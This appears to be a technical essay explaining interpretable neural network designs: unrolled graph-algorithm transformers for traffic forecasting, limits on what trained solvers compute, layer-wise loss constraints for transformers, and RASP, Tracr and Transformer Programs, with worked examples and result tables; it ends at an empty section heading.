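Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Interpretable Transformer via Mixed Graph Algorithm Unrolling for Traffic Forecast*, started from the problem of filling in missing readings on a road network. They unrolled a solver for this problem into a transformer-like network with only 38,000 parameters and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Qi, Do and colleagues (2025) had described the design a year earlier in *Lightweight Transformer via Unrolling of Mixed Graph Algorithms for Traffic Forecast*. The starting point was more modest than that of CRATE, whose designers began with an ambitious theory of good representations and loosened it to gain accuracy.

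There is now a theorem about what training the solver can and cannot achieve in a closely related network that denoises images.

### Smoothness on a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by weighted edges. A graph signal assigns one number to every node. In the traffic problem, the nodes are road sensors and the signal might be the speed at each sensor.

Take three sensors along a road, with an edge of weight 1 between sensors 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − W, where W lists the edge weights and D has each node's total weight on its diagonal. Here its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Its main use is to measure how much a signal x varies across the edges:

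xᵀLx = Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Readings of 60, 20 and 60 score 40² + 40² = 3,200, while readings of 50, 40 and 50 score 200. A signal with a low score is smooth on the graph.

If the readings y are noisy, we can find a smooth signal x close to them by minimising ‖y − x‖² + μxᵀLx. The solution is x = (I + μL)⁻¹y. With μ = 1, this turns 60, 20, 60 into 50, 40, 50.

The formula above is a low-pass filter, which keeps slowly varying patterns and weakens jagged ones. Any signal on these three nodes is a sum of multiples of the patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). L multiplies these patterns by 0, 1 and 3, while the formula multiplies them by 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The readings 60, 20, 60 are 46.7 times the first pattern plus 13.3 times the third, so smoothing keeps the first part unchanged and cuts the third to a quarter of its size.

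The same method fills in missing values. Suppose sensors 1 and 3 read 60 and 40, and sensor 2 is broken. If the first term covers only the working sensors, the minimiser is 55, 50, 45, so the estimate for sensor 2 is 50. If the edge between sensors 1 and 2 has weight 3 instead of 1, the minimiser is 54, 52, 46. Forecasting works the same way, with future readings treated as missing values. The result depends heavily on the graph, which is why Qi and colleagues let the network learn it.

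### The objective and the ADMM solver

Their network uses two graphs. An undirected graph joins, at a single moment, sensors connected by road. A directed graph has edges from each sensor's recent readings to its later ones. The directed Laplacian, L_d, compares a reading with a weighted average of the earlier readings that point to it. If the earlier readings are 50 and 54, with weights 0.25 and 0.75, the average is 53, and a reading of 56 gives a difference of 3.

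With a, b and c for the strengths of the penalties, the quantity to minimise is

‖y − Hx‖² + a xᵀLᵤx + b‖L_d x‖² + c‖L_d x‖₁

H selects the readings that have been observed, and Lᵤ is the Laplacian of the road graph. The squared term penalises large changes over time heavily. The absolute-value term, as in sparse coding, favours changes of exactly zero but allows an occasional jump.

ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, makes such a problem easier by giving some of its terms their own copy of the signal. It improves each copy in turn and keeps a running record of how much the copies disagree, which it uses to pull them together. The three sensors show how this works. Let x stay close to the readings y, let the copy z be smooth, and let u be the record of disagreement. With one convenient setting of the penalty on disagreement, each iteration does the following:

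1. x = (y + z − u)/2
2. z = (I + L)⁻¹(x + u)
3. u increases by x − z

Starting from z = y and u = 0, the first iteration gives x = (60, 20, 60), z = (50, 40, 50) and u = (10, −20, 10). The second gives x = (50, 40, 50), the exact answer. Most problems need many more iterations.

Qi and colleagues use one copy of x for smoothness along roads, another for squared smoothness over time, and a third variable for the differences L_d x. Each iteration solves three linear systems, shrinks the differences towards zero as ISTA does, and updates the records of how far the variables disagree. Each iteration becomes a block of the network.

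The algorithm solves the linear systems with conjugate gradient, a method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the system's matrix and combines the results using two numbers per step, α and β. The textbook version recomputes both from the remaining error, so they differ from one input to the next. In the unrolled network, training sets them as constants, within limits that Qi and colleagues impose. Training also sets the penalties. The training loss is the error in the recovered sequence, past and future, and has no term for the objective above. As with LISTA, the constants that give the best forecasts need not make the network minimise that objective or any other.

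### The learned graph as attention

Graph-learning modules sit between groups of these blocks. A module computes a short feature vector fᵢ for each node from nearby readings and the node's position, then measures the distance between two nodes as

d(i, j) = (fᵢ − fⱼ)ᵀM(fᵢ − fⱼ)

where training sets M and the function that produces the features. An edge's weight is exp(−d), divided by a normalising factor. For the directed graph, that factor makes the weights of the edges into a node sum to one. Two earlier readings at distances 0 and 1.1, for example, get weights of about 0.75 and 0.25.

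This is the softmax of ordinary attention with −d as the match score. *Interpretable Lightweight Transformer via Unrolling of Learned Graph Smoothness Priors*, by Do, Eftekhar and colleagues, had already used this correspondence to build image networks. The main savings come from omitting large query, key and value matrices and from limiting each node's attention to its road neighbours and its own recent past.

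Qi and colleagues treat the ADMM block as the replacement for the MLP. The match is loose, because an MLP handles each position separately and the solver's purpose is to move information between positions. Cai, Cheung and Chen (2024), in *Unrolling Plug-and-Play Gradient Graph Laplacian Regularizer for Image Restoration*, describe a similar solver as the second half of attention, the part that uses the weights to mix values. That seems the better description of the ADMM block, in which only the shrinkage step resembles what an MLP does.

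### Forecast errors, size and amount of data

The tests used two standard datasets: PEMS03, which contains traffic flow from 358 sensors, and METR-LA, which contains speeds from 207. The table gives errors for forecasts one hour ahead. MAE is the mean absolute error, and RMSE is the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses. VAR is a classical statistical method, STID and SimpleTM are networks built mainly from MLPs, and PDFormer, STAEformer and PatchSTG are transformers.

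| Model | Parameters | PEMS03 RMSE | PEMS03 MAE | METR-LA RMSE | METR-LA MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | not given | 30.54 | 18.31 | 12.59 | 6.99 |
| STID | 123,000 | 31.88 | 20.82 | 12.61 | 5.21 |
| PDFormer | 531,000 | 27.16 | 17.26 | 12.17 | 4.81 |
| SimpleTM | 540,000 | 25.56 | 15.97 | 11.96 | 5.49 |
| STAEformer | 1,404,000 | 38.36 | 23.68 | 12.58 | 4.79 |
| PatchSTG | 2,283,000 | 25.09 | 15.76 | 14.12 | 5.80 |
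| Unrolled network | 38,000 | 26.96 | 16.58 | 12.17 | 5.27 |

The unrolled network has 7.2 per cent of PDFormer's parameters. It is slightly more accurate than PDFormer on PEMS03, while on METR-LA it ties on one measure and does worse on the other. It is not the most accurate model in any column of the results table. Qi and colleagues say it ranked in the top three in four of six runs (two datasets, three forecast lengths). By RMSE I count three, or four if VAR, an older statistical method, is excluded, because VAR has a lower error than the network at two hours on METR-LA (14.83 against 15.19).

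Qi and colleagues found that PDFormer was more accurate on PEMS03 than the network derived from the graph algorithm when both trained on the full dataset, but that PDFormer's accuracy collapsed when data were scarce. This would be expected from structural regularisation, because a network that can only smooth signals over a graph has less to learn and so needs fewer examples. With plenty of data, a more flexible network can find patterns that smoothing misses.

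The extra copies in ADMM are also there partly to help training. Without an absolute-value penalty, the problem is a single linear system that conjugate gradient could solve directly. Cai and colleagues say they add copies anyway "to induce a richer set of network parameters". Their versions with more copies have more parameters, need more training data and usually restore images better. In the traffic network, a version without the splitting failed. The copies don't change the answer if the solver runs to convergence, so their benefit must come from how a trained solver uses them in a few iterations.

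### What a user can read from the graphs

Qi and colleagues use "interpretable" in the narrow sense usual for unrolled networks. Cai and colleagues explain in a footnote that it means "each unrolled neural layer corresponds to a specific iteration" of an optimisation algorithm, which is true even of an unrolled network with random weights.

For a given input, a user can look up in the learned graphs which neighbouring sensors the network treats as similar to a particular sensor, and how much weight it gives the reading from five minutes ago compared with older ones. The network uses these weights to compute its forecast, so changing one changes the forecast.

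But they don't give the total influence of one sensor on another. In the three-sensor example, sensors 1 and 3 share no edge, yet the first row of (I + L)⁻¹ is (5/8, 2/8, 1/8), so sensor 3 has a weight of 1/8 in the estimate for sensor 1. An analyst could compute such weights for the trained solver because, once the graph is fixed, it is linear apart from the shrinkage. It is harder to explain why two sensors ended up close together in feature space. The algorithm doesn't explain this, since the features come from a learned function that it doesn't constrain.

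### A limit on what a trained solver can compute

In *Unrolling a Graph-Laplacian Denoiser Realizes Only Compositions of Polynomial Graph Filters*, Hosseini (2026) worked out how much one image denoiser can gain by learning its solver's constants if the graph stays fixed. He had built the denoiser with Do, Cheung and Tanaka, and their original paper, *Constructing an Interpretable Deep Denoiser by Unrolling Graph Laplacian Regularizer* (2024), called it "100% interpretable" because each layer corresponds to one conjugate-gradient iteration.

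The denoiser starts from a known smoothing operation Ψ, a matrix that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels nearby. Under mild conditions, Ψ equals (I + μL)⁻¹ for some graph, so denoising an image y amounts to solving Ψ⁻¹x = y. The network does this in two stages:

1. It approximates Ψ⁻¹ by a Taylor expansion, a weighted sum of powers of Ψ up to the power K.
2. It runs m steps of conjugate gradient on the resulting system.

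With the original coefficients and enough terms and steps, this just reproduces Ψy. Training the coefficients of both stages was intended to produce a better denoiser.

Hosseini proved that, for any values of those coefficients, the output is P(Ψ)y, where P is a polynomial of degree at most K(m − 1). The proof follows the vectors through the solver. Write A for the approximation to Ψ⁻¹. Conjugate gradient starts from y, and its first two estimates are

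x₁ = α₀y

x₂ = (α₀ + α₁ + α₁β₀)y − α₀α₁Ay

Each further step multiplies by A once more and adds up vectors already computed. The learned constants only scale those vectors, so after m steps the output is a linear combination of y, Ay and so on up to Aᵐ⁻¹y. The set of all such combinations is a Krylov subspace. Since A is a polynomial of degree K in Ψ, the output is a polynomial in Ψ applied to y.

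In the three-sensor example, Ψ multiplies the three patterns by 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so P(Ψ) multiplies them by P(1), P(1/2) and P(1/4). Training can change P, and so how much of each pattern is kept, but not the patterns themselves. Given the readings 60, 20, 60, every such filter returns equal values for sensors 1 and 3, even if the true values differ.

The network cannot even produce every polynomial of its own degree. Hosseini used K = 10 and m = 3, which allows degree 20. A polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients, but the network has only 17 learned numbers, so the filters it can produce span at most 17 dimensions of a 21-dimensional space. In a smaller case, substituting one quadratic into another gives a polynomial of degree 4 or less, but no choice of quadratics gives λ⁴ + λ.

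### The solver against a plain polynomial

If the network can only produce polynomials in Ψ, one could learn a polynomial directly. Hosseini compared the two on small greyscale image patches with added noise, giving each method 17 parameters. The direct version used a polynomial of degree 16 in Bernstein form, a way of writing polynomials that makes it easy to start from Ψ itself. Quality is in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better, with the spread over three runs:

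| Method | Learned parameters | Quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ without training | 0 | 20.00 ± 0.76 |
| Unrolled solver | 17 | 26.65 ± 1.67 |
| Direct polynomial | 17 | 27.52 ± 0.60 |
| Best degree-20 polynomial for the training data | 21 | 28.08 ± 0.42 |

Training helps a great deal, but the solver's structure doesn't seem to. The 0.87 dB gap between the two trained methods is smaller than the spread of the unrolled solver's results, so it is weak evidence that the direct polynomial is more accurate. The polynomial was clearly easier to train, though. It passed 25.65 dB within 100 steps in every run, while the unrolled solver needed 1,200 to 1,300. Changing the learning rate moved the solver's final result by 3.95 dB, compared with 0.29 dB for the polynomial. At the start of training, the solver's 17 parameters could change the filter in only 12 independent ways, because some adjustments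 in one stage cancel adjustments in the other.

The experiment also undercuts one of the 2024 paper's reasons for the design, that the known denoiser provided a guaranteed starting point that training could only improve. With ten Taylor terms and three solver steps, the untrained network scored 2.4 dB, far below the 20 dB of the denoiser it was supposed to reproduce. Hosseini calculated that approximating Ψ⁻¹ to within 1 per cent would take at least 488 terms.

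The solver is also no more meaningful than the fitted polynomial. Hosseini points out that a polynomial filter that keeps some of every pattern and amplifies none exactly solves a smoothing problem, though with a different Laplacian from the original. The truncated solver approximately solves the original problem. A user who has the fitted polynomial therefore learns little more from knowing that each layer has the form of a conjugate-gradient step.

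### Why learning the graph escapes the limit

The theorem covers only solvers whose step constants are the same for every input, which rules out textbook conjugate gradient.

Part of the result also applies to networks without a Taylor expansion, such as Qi's and Cai's. With fixed step constants, m steps of conjugate gradient still produce only polynomials of degree m − 1 in that layer's matrix. The count of 17 against 21 dimensions does not apply, because it comes from substituting one polynomial into another. Absolute-value penalties add some flexibility, but only through the shrinkage between linear solves.

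Learning the graph, by contrast, changes the matrix itself and therefore the patterns that the filter can keep or remove. If the edge between sensors 1 and 2 has weight 3 instead of 1, smoothing the readings 60, 20, 60 gives 46.7, 42.2, 51.1. Sensors 1 and 3 now get different values, which no polynomial in the old Ψ could give them. A network that learns a new graph every few blocks applies filters built on different matrices in succession, and Hosseini leaves open what such a network can compute.

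The traffic network's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to its flexibility. Learning a few more solver constants may add no flexibility, while a small change to the feature function can change every edge. The solver is the best-understood part of the network, and also the part where training is least able to produce surprising behaviour. Most of the flexibility is in the graph-learning module, whose features have no prescribed meaning, so a faithful account of a trained network would have to explain those features as well as the solver.

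The conference summary, *Lightweight and Interpretable Transformer via Unrolling of Mixed Graph Algorithms*, suggests that the approach could extend well beyond traffic. *Deep Unrolling of Lanczos-based Laplacian Eigensolver for Crop Classification in Satellite Images* (2026) reports that related networks already classify brain recordings and satellite images of crops. In *Unrolling Lanczos for Ideal Low-Pass Graph Filter Approximation*, Eftekhar, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on language. They replaced self-attention in a transformer block with a learned graph and an unrolled version of the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates a graph's smoothest patterns using a series of perpendicular vectors.

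Training could make those vectors non-perpendicular, losing the property that makes the textbook algorithm accurate for individual patterns. The vectors still span the same Krylov subspace, so here too the learned constants affect only which result the solver reaches within that subspace. Learning them still improved accuracy. On a task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, the trained version scored 61.8 per cent, against 55.4 per cent with the textbook constants and 61.9 per cent with ordinary self-attention. On recognising paraphrases, it scored 69.6 per cent, against 68.9 and 68.4. The learned solver did about as well as attention on these small tests, but it did so by departing from the algorithm that was supposed to explain it.

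## Training layers to descend like an optimiser

The usual training loss depends only on a network's final output, so a layer can do anything, including undoing the previous layer's work, as long as the last layer gets the answer right. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, ICML 2026) changes the training rule so that every layer has to reduce the average loss by a set fraction. The paper applies this rule to unrolled transformers and to ordinary ones such as RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model that was not derived from an algorithm.

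### Why trained layers stop descending

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues start by observing that trained unrolled transformers don't improve steadily from layer to layer. For example, they trained DUST, a video transformer unrolled from a sparse-coding problem, with three, five and seven layers, and the loss didn't fall steadily in any version. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, had seen something similar in a ten-layer LISTA, where the first and last layers made nearly all the progress. For CRATE, the measurements by Yu and colleagues conflict with those by Hu and colleagues.

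Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the learned weights need not meet the conditions under which a layer descends. Their unrolled transformer UT, for example, comes from Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, who looked for an energy (a quantity to minimise) that attention reduces. In their update, each token becomes a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

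exp(−½‖yⱼ‖²) exp(yᵢ · yⱼ)

where y is the token vector after multiplication by a learned matrix. Softmax attention leaves out the first factor. This makes no difference if all the vectors have the same length, because the factor is then the same for every token and cancels. If training produces vectors of different lengths, the proof of descent no longer covers the layer.

The second reason is that training an unrolled network is a two-level problem. At the inner level, the weights are fixed and the layers should find the representation with the lowest energy. At the outer level, the weights should make that representation useful for the task. Ordinary training works only on the outer level, so the last layer's output need not minimise the energy. The one-number ISTA network with step size 2.5 had both problems, since it matched its training target but could not converge to the minimiser.

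Designers can also enforce the conditions directly. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) built a language model that applies one block repeatedly. Each step follows the gradient of an energy, after a learned matrix multiplies that gradient. They proved that if the matrix has a restricted form, each token's energy falls once the tokens before it have settled. Without the restriction, the energy may rise, but they note that versions whose energy falls don't necessarily perform best.

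### The constraint and its multipliers

Let fₗ be the average loss if the network stopped after layer l. The constraint is

fₗ ≤ (1 − α)fₗ₋₁

where α is between 0 and 1. In a video denoiser, each layer's output is already a reconstruction, so its loss is easy to compute. In a text classifier, a single linear readout, shared by all layers, turns any layer's output into label probabilities.

This is the loss on the task, so the constraint acts on the outer level. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues expect an unrolled architecture to handle the inner level "by construction", but the first reason they give for non-monotonic behaviour casts doubt on that. Their layer-by-layer curves show the task loss, so we can't tell from them whether a constrained UT or DUST also lowers its energy.

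To train with the constraints, they add a penalty for each one to the final loss, which gives the Lagrangian

f_L + Σ λₗ(fₗ − (1 − α)fₗ₋₁)

Each multiplier λₗ sets the price of violating one layer's constraint. For every batch of data, training makes two updates:

1. It adjusts the weights to lower the Lagrangian, with the multipliers held fixed.
2. It raises the multiplier of each layer that violates its constraint, in proportion to the violation, and lowers the others, stopping at zero.

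Consider a three-layer network with α = 0.2. The first layer has no predecessor, so its constraint uses a fixed reference loss, here 1.00. If all the multipliers start at 0.10 and the step size for updating them is 0.5, one update might look like this:

| Layer | Loss | Limit | Loss minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.25 |
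| 3 | 0.50 | 0.72 | −0.22 | 0 |

Layer 2 violates its constraint, so its multiplier grows. Layer 3 easily meets its constraint, but only because layer 2's loss is so high. If layer 2's loss falls to 0.60, the limit for layer 3 drops to 0.48. Layer 3's loss of 0.50 is then too high, and its multiplier starts to grow as well. Hadou and colleagues point out that a designer can also use a large multiplier to identify which constraint is hardest to satisfy.

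With the new multipliers, the model's weights are trained to minimise f₃ + 0.25f₂ − 0.125f₁, apart from a constant. Raising the loss at layer 1 therefore lowers the objective, because it loosens the limit on layer 2. The fixed reference limits this effect, since layer 1's own multiplier grows if its loss goes above 0.80. In DUST, when the weights on the terms of its objective were learnable, training drove one of them to zero and satisfied the constraints trivially, so Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues fixed those weights by hand.

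### What the theory guarantees

They prove that, as a constrained network gets deeper, the loss at its best layer comes within a margin of the lowest loss that any function could achieve. The margin shrinks with more training data and with a larger α. If the inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, the margin grows by an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

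The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly, that the network can approximate any function closely, and that averages over the training data are close to the true averages. It also assumes that training reaches a stationary point of the Lagrangian and that some setting of the weights satisfies every constraint with some margin.

Even then, each constraint holds only with high probability. If 24 constraints each held independently with 95 per cent probability, all would hold only 29 per cent of the time. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that occasional violations need not matter because later layers shrink the errors of earlier ones. With α = 0.2, an excess loss of 0.1 contributes at most 0.033 after five more layers that meet their constraints.

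The assumption that all constraints can hold is the hardest to accept. If the data are noisy and no predictor can get the average loss below 0.3, a network that starts from 1.00 with α = 0.2 can satisfy at most five constraints, because the sixth requires a loss of 0.26. But the theorem concerns networks of unlimited depth. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption often fails, so in most experiments they let training exceed the limits with a penalty.

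One step of the proof also seems to assume too much. To bound the loss when a layer violates its constraint, the proof treats the trained weights as approximating the ideal function, but the stated assumption is only that some weights do. The 2023 proof by Hadou and colleagues used the largest possible value here, which gives a looser but safer bound.

### Film reviews and noisy video

The main experiment on text used IMDb film reviews, which the model had to label positive or negative. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues added random noise to the token vectors during training, then tested with both less and more noise. In an ordinarily trained RoBERTa, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19, while in the constrained version it fell much more smoothly.

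Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed, but the constrained RoBERTa was more accurate under heavy noise. At a noise level of 1.65 times the natural spread of the token vectors, accuracy over three random seeds rose from 65 per cent without a constraint to over 75 per cent with α = 0.5. The constrained model was also more accurate when random characters were replaced and random words were deleted. The next table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against test noise (higher is better) for models trained at noise level 0.8. DistilBERT is a smaller ordinary language model.

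| Model | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.828 | 1.719 |
| DistilBERT | 1.738 | 1.704 |
| UT, 3 layers | 1.740 | 1.735 |
| UT, 9 layers | 1.724 | 1.724 |

UT is the only one of these models with an architecture derived from an algorithm, and the constraint barely helped it. Its score changed by at most 0.012 across all depths and training noise levels. The benefit in the ordinary models therefore doesn't depend on having an algorithm built in. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger ordinary model, also benefited. With GPT-5 as judge, the constrained Llama won half of the comparisons on clean inputs and 70 per cent under heavy noise.

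The video results are more mixed. The task was to remove noise from surveillance footage, using DUST, UT and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). In the nine main comparisons, the constrained network did better under unfamiliar noise in five, about the same in three and slightly worse in one. In the full set of experiments, it had the lower average error in 74 of 105 settings, with some very large failures:

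| Network and dataset | Training noise | Constrained RMSE | Unconstrained RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUST, 5 layers, Avenue | 0.15 | 14.7 | 28.3 |
| DUST, 7 layers, ShanghaiTech | 0.11 | 138.4 | 13.5 |
| UT, 3 layers, UCSD | 0.13 | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| UT, 7 layers, ShanghaiTech | 0.13 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| ViT, 12 layers, UCSD | 0.15 | 12.7 | 14.6 |

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues blame the worst results on runs in which the alternating updates failed to converge. They also found that constrained DUST improved with depth on one dataset, as the theory predicts. UT did not follow this pattern. Its constrained version had the lower error in 14 of 15 settings with three layers, but in only 5 of 15 with seven.

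In the DUST comparison, the constrained version also learned a separate dictionary for each layer, while the unconstrained one shared a single dictionary across all layers. Some of the difference between them may come from the constrained version's extra flexibility. Separate dictionaries also change the energy from one layer to the next, so the layers no longer take steps on a single objective.

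Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues call the extra computation and memory negligible, because the method adds only one multiplier per layer and reuses activations the network already computes. They give no training times. The claim is plausible for a classifier with two labels, but less so for Llama, where computing every layer's loss means making a prediction over the whole vocabulary 32 times instead of once. Tuning adds more computation, since the language experiments needed a search of five runs per setting. Users also have to check that training ended with the constraints satisfied.

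### What a falling loss explains

The ordinary RoBERTa's middle layers may have made progress despite the spike in its loss. The loss at each layer is measured by applying the final readout, and an ordinary network may hold information in a form that this readout can't use. The same problem affects the logit lens, a post-hoc method that applies a language model's output matrix to its intermediate layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for more than half of the layers in two models, the lens often just returned the input token.

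Their alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer, a matrix and a constant vector, so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. With this correction, the predictions read from ordinary language models with up to 20 billion parameters tended to improve with each successive layer. The correction may compute part of the prediction itself, like the probe that doubled its input. Still, gradual improvement may be common in ordinary transformers, and the constraint may partly just make it visible through one shared readout.

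Older evidence from image networks supports this. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* that blocks which add to a running vector tend to move it in a direction that lowers the loss. The later layers did this mostly, while the first few built new features. Requiring every layer to lower the loss leaves the first few less room to build those features.

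A falling loss shows how much each layer improves the prediction, but not how the layer does it. If layer 10 of the film-review classifier cuts the loss by a fifth, it may have counted hostile adjectives or identified what a "not" applies to, and the curve would look the same. With two labels, the loss depends on only one direction in RoBERTa's vector of 1,024 numbers. A network could therefore satisfy the constraint by steadily improving its prediction in that direction, while the later layers do their main computation in the rest of the vector.

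The curve is also an average over many inputs. In a constrained RoBERTa with α = 0.2, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues found that the loss for individual reviews fell at 70.8 per cent of steps. About seven of the 24 layers therefore failed to improve the prediction for a typical review, so someone explaining a particular answer could not assume that every layer had improved it.

Interventions could test whether later layers use the prediction that the readout extracts. Belrose and colleagues edited the model's activations to remove the directions that most influenced their tuned lens, and found that these directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on their constrained networks, look for circuits, or check whether people could predict the networks' behaviour any better. Their evidence therefore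 supports the method as a way to make transformers more robust, but doesn't show whether it makes them easier to explain.

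## Transformers constrained to be readable programs

The constraint on RoBERTa's layers set how much each layer should improve the prediction, but not how it should do so. Other researchers instead allow each part of a transformer only a few simple operations, such as copying a value from another position or looking up an entry in a table, so that software can translate the trained network into a program. Training still determines which operations to use and how to combine them.

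### RASP: counting letters with attention

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a language for describing what a transformer can compute. Every RASP variable holds one value for each token position. A program starts with the tokens and their position numbers and builds new variables from them. It can combine values at the same position, which corresponds to an MLP. To move information between positions, it uses two operations that together correspond to an attention head. For each position, *select* marks the positions that meet a condition, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions.

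A further operation, *selector_width*, counts the marked positions. With it, two lines are enough to work out how often each token occurs:

same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)

count = selector_width(same)

On the input "hello", the first line marks every pair of positions with the same letter, and the second adds up each row:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
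| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A real attention head cannot count directly because its attention weights sum to one. The usual solution is to put a start marker before the first token. Suppose the head at the letter l spreads its weight evenly over the marker and the two l's, and reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else. Its output is 1/3, which the MLP can convert into a count of 2, so one head and one MLP are enough for this task. In general, a RASP program gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads that a task requires.

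A transformer that could run a program won't necessarily learn it. Weiss and colleagues trained one to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often, and added a penalty for attention patterns that differed from those of their RASP program. The model reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with patterns much like the program's. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity between RASP programs and trained transformers varied by task, and the patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

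### Tracr: from program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler assigns each variable its own directions in the residual stream. It turns selections into query and key matrices, and calculations within a position into MLPs that act as lookup tables or approximate a function with straight segments. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one holds the answer.

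Researchers mainly use compiled networks to test interpretability tools, since they can compare a tool's explanation with the program they compiled. But compiled networks are laid out much more neatly than trained ones. When Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen, the compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions.

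### Transformer Programs: from weights to program

In Tracr, a person writes the whole algorithm. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead trained a restricted transformer on examples and then converted it into Python.

In a Transformer Program, each head or MLP appends its output to the residual stream as a new named variable instead of adding it to the existing contents, so different results never mix. Most variables are categorical, meaning they take one of a small number of values, such as the eight letters of a toy alphabet.

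Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table assigns a single key value to every possible query value, for example "if the current position is 5, look for position 4". The head uses hard attention, so it puts all its weight on one position, either the nearest match or, if nothing matches, the first token. Other heads count matches, as *selector_width* does. Each MLP reads only two variables, so the converter can write it out as a lookup table by trying every pair of values. The last step, an ordinary linear classifier, is less readable. It gives each variable a real-valued weight for every possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

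Training has to choose which variables each head reads and what goes in its table. These choices are all-or-nothing, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect, which leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient. Friedman and colleagues got round this with Gumbel-softmax. For each choice, the network keeps a score for every option, adds random noise, divides by a number called the temperature and applies softmax. Without the noise, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at temperature 3, so the head reads a blend of two variables. At temperature 0.1, the first option gets more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. The researchers lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training (annealing), then kept only the top option for each choice.

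They first tried this on sequences such as a1b2b2a, where the network should answer 1 because 1 followed the earlier a. A network with two layers of one head each made no errors on the test set. The converter's code for this network implements an induction head, which other researchers had found in ordinary transformers through circuit analysis.

### Accuracy by task and input size

The main tests used the algorithmic tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs were at most 8 tokens long, or 16 for the bracket tasks. Accuracy is the share of individual output tokens that were correct, and the shortened programs omit redundant branches:

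| Task | Accuracy (%) | Lines of Python | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
| Count tokens that occur equally often | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

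Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks, except those that involve counting, for which Transformer Programs have a special kind of head. Accuracy fell for both when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length to 16, and fell further when they also doubled the vocabulary to 16. It fell more for Transformer Programs, which were over 50 points behind in the hardest setting.

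To find out why, they examined string reversal. In the restricted architecture, a person can write a program with two layers and one head per layer that reverses strings of any length. The first head finds the length, the MLP works out which position to copy from, and the second head copies the token. Gradient descent couldn't find this algorithm from random weights. A two-layer network trained on strings of up to 16 tokens got only about 24 per cent of tokens right. When they set both heads by hand, along with the variables that the MLP reads, and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9 per cent. When they left the second head's table to training as well, the best run reached only 40 per cent.

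On language tasks, Transformer Programs looked more competitive. The simple baseline below ignores context. It identifies named entities (people, places and organisations) by giving each word its most common label, and for the other tasks it only counts words.

| Task | Simple baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (F1 score) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
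| Type of question (%) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film review sentiment (%) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective (%) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic (%) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

On the last three tasks, counting words does almost as well as either network, so the results show little about how much the constraint reduces performance. The standard transformers were also small and, apart from ready-made word vectors, were trained only on each task's own data. Even the pretrained language models of 2023 would have been much harder to beat.

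### What a person can learn from the code

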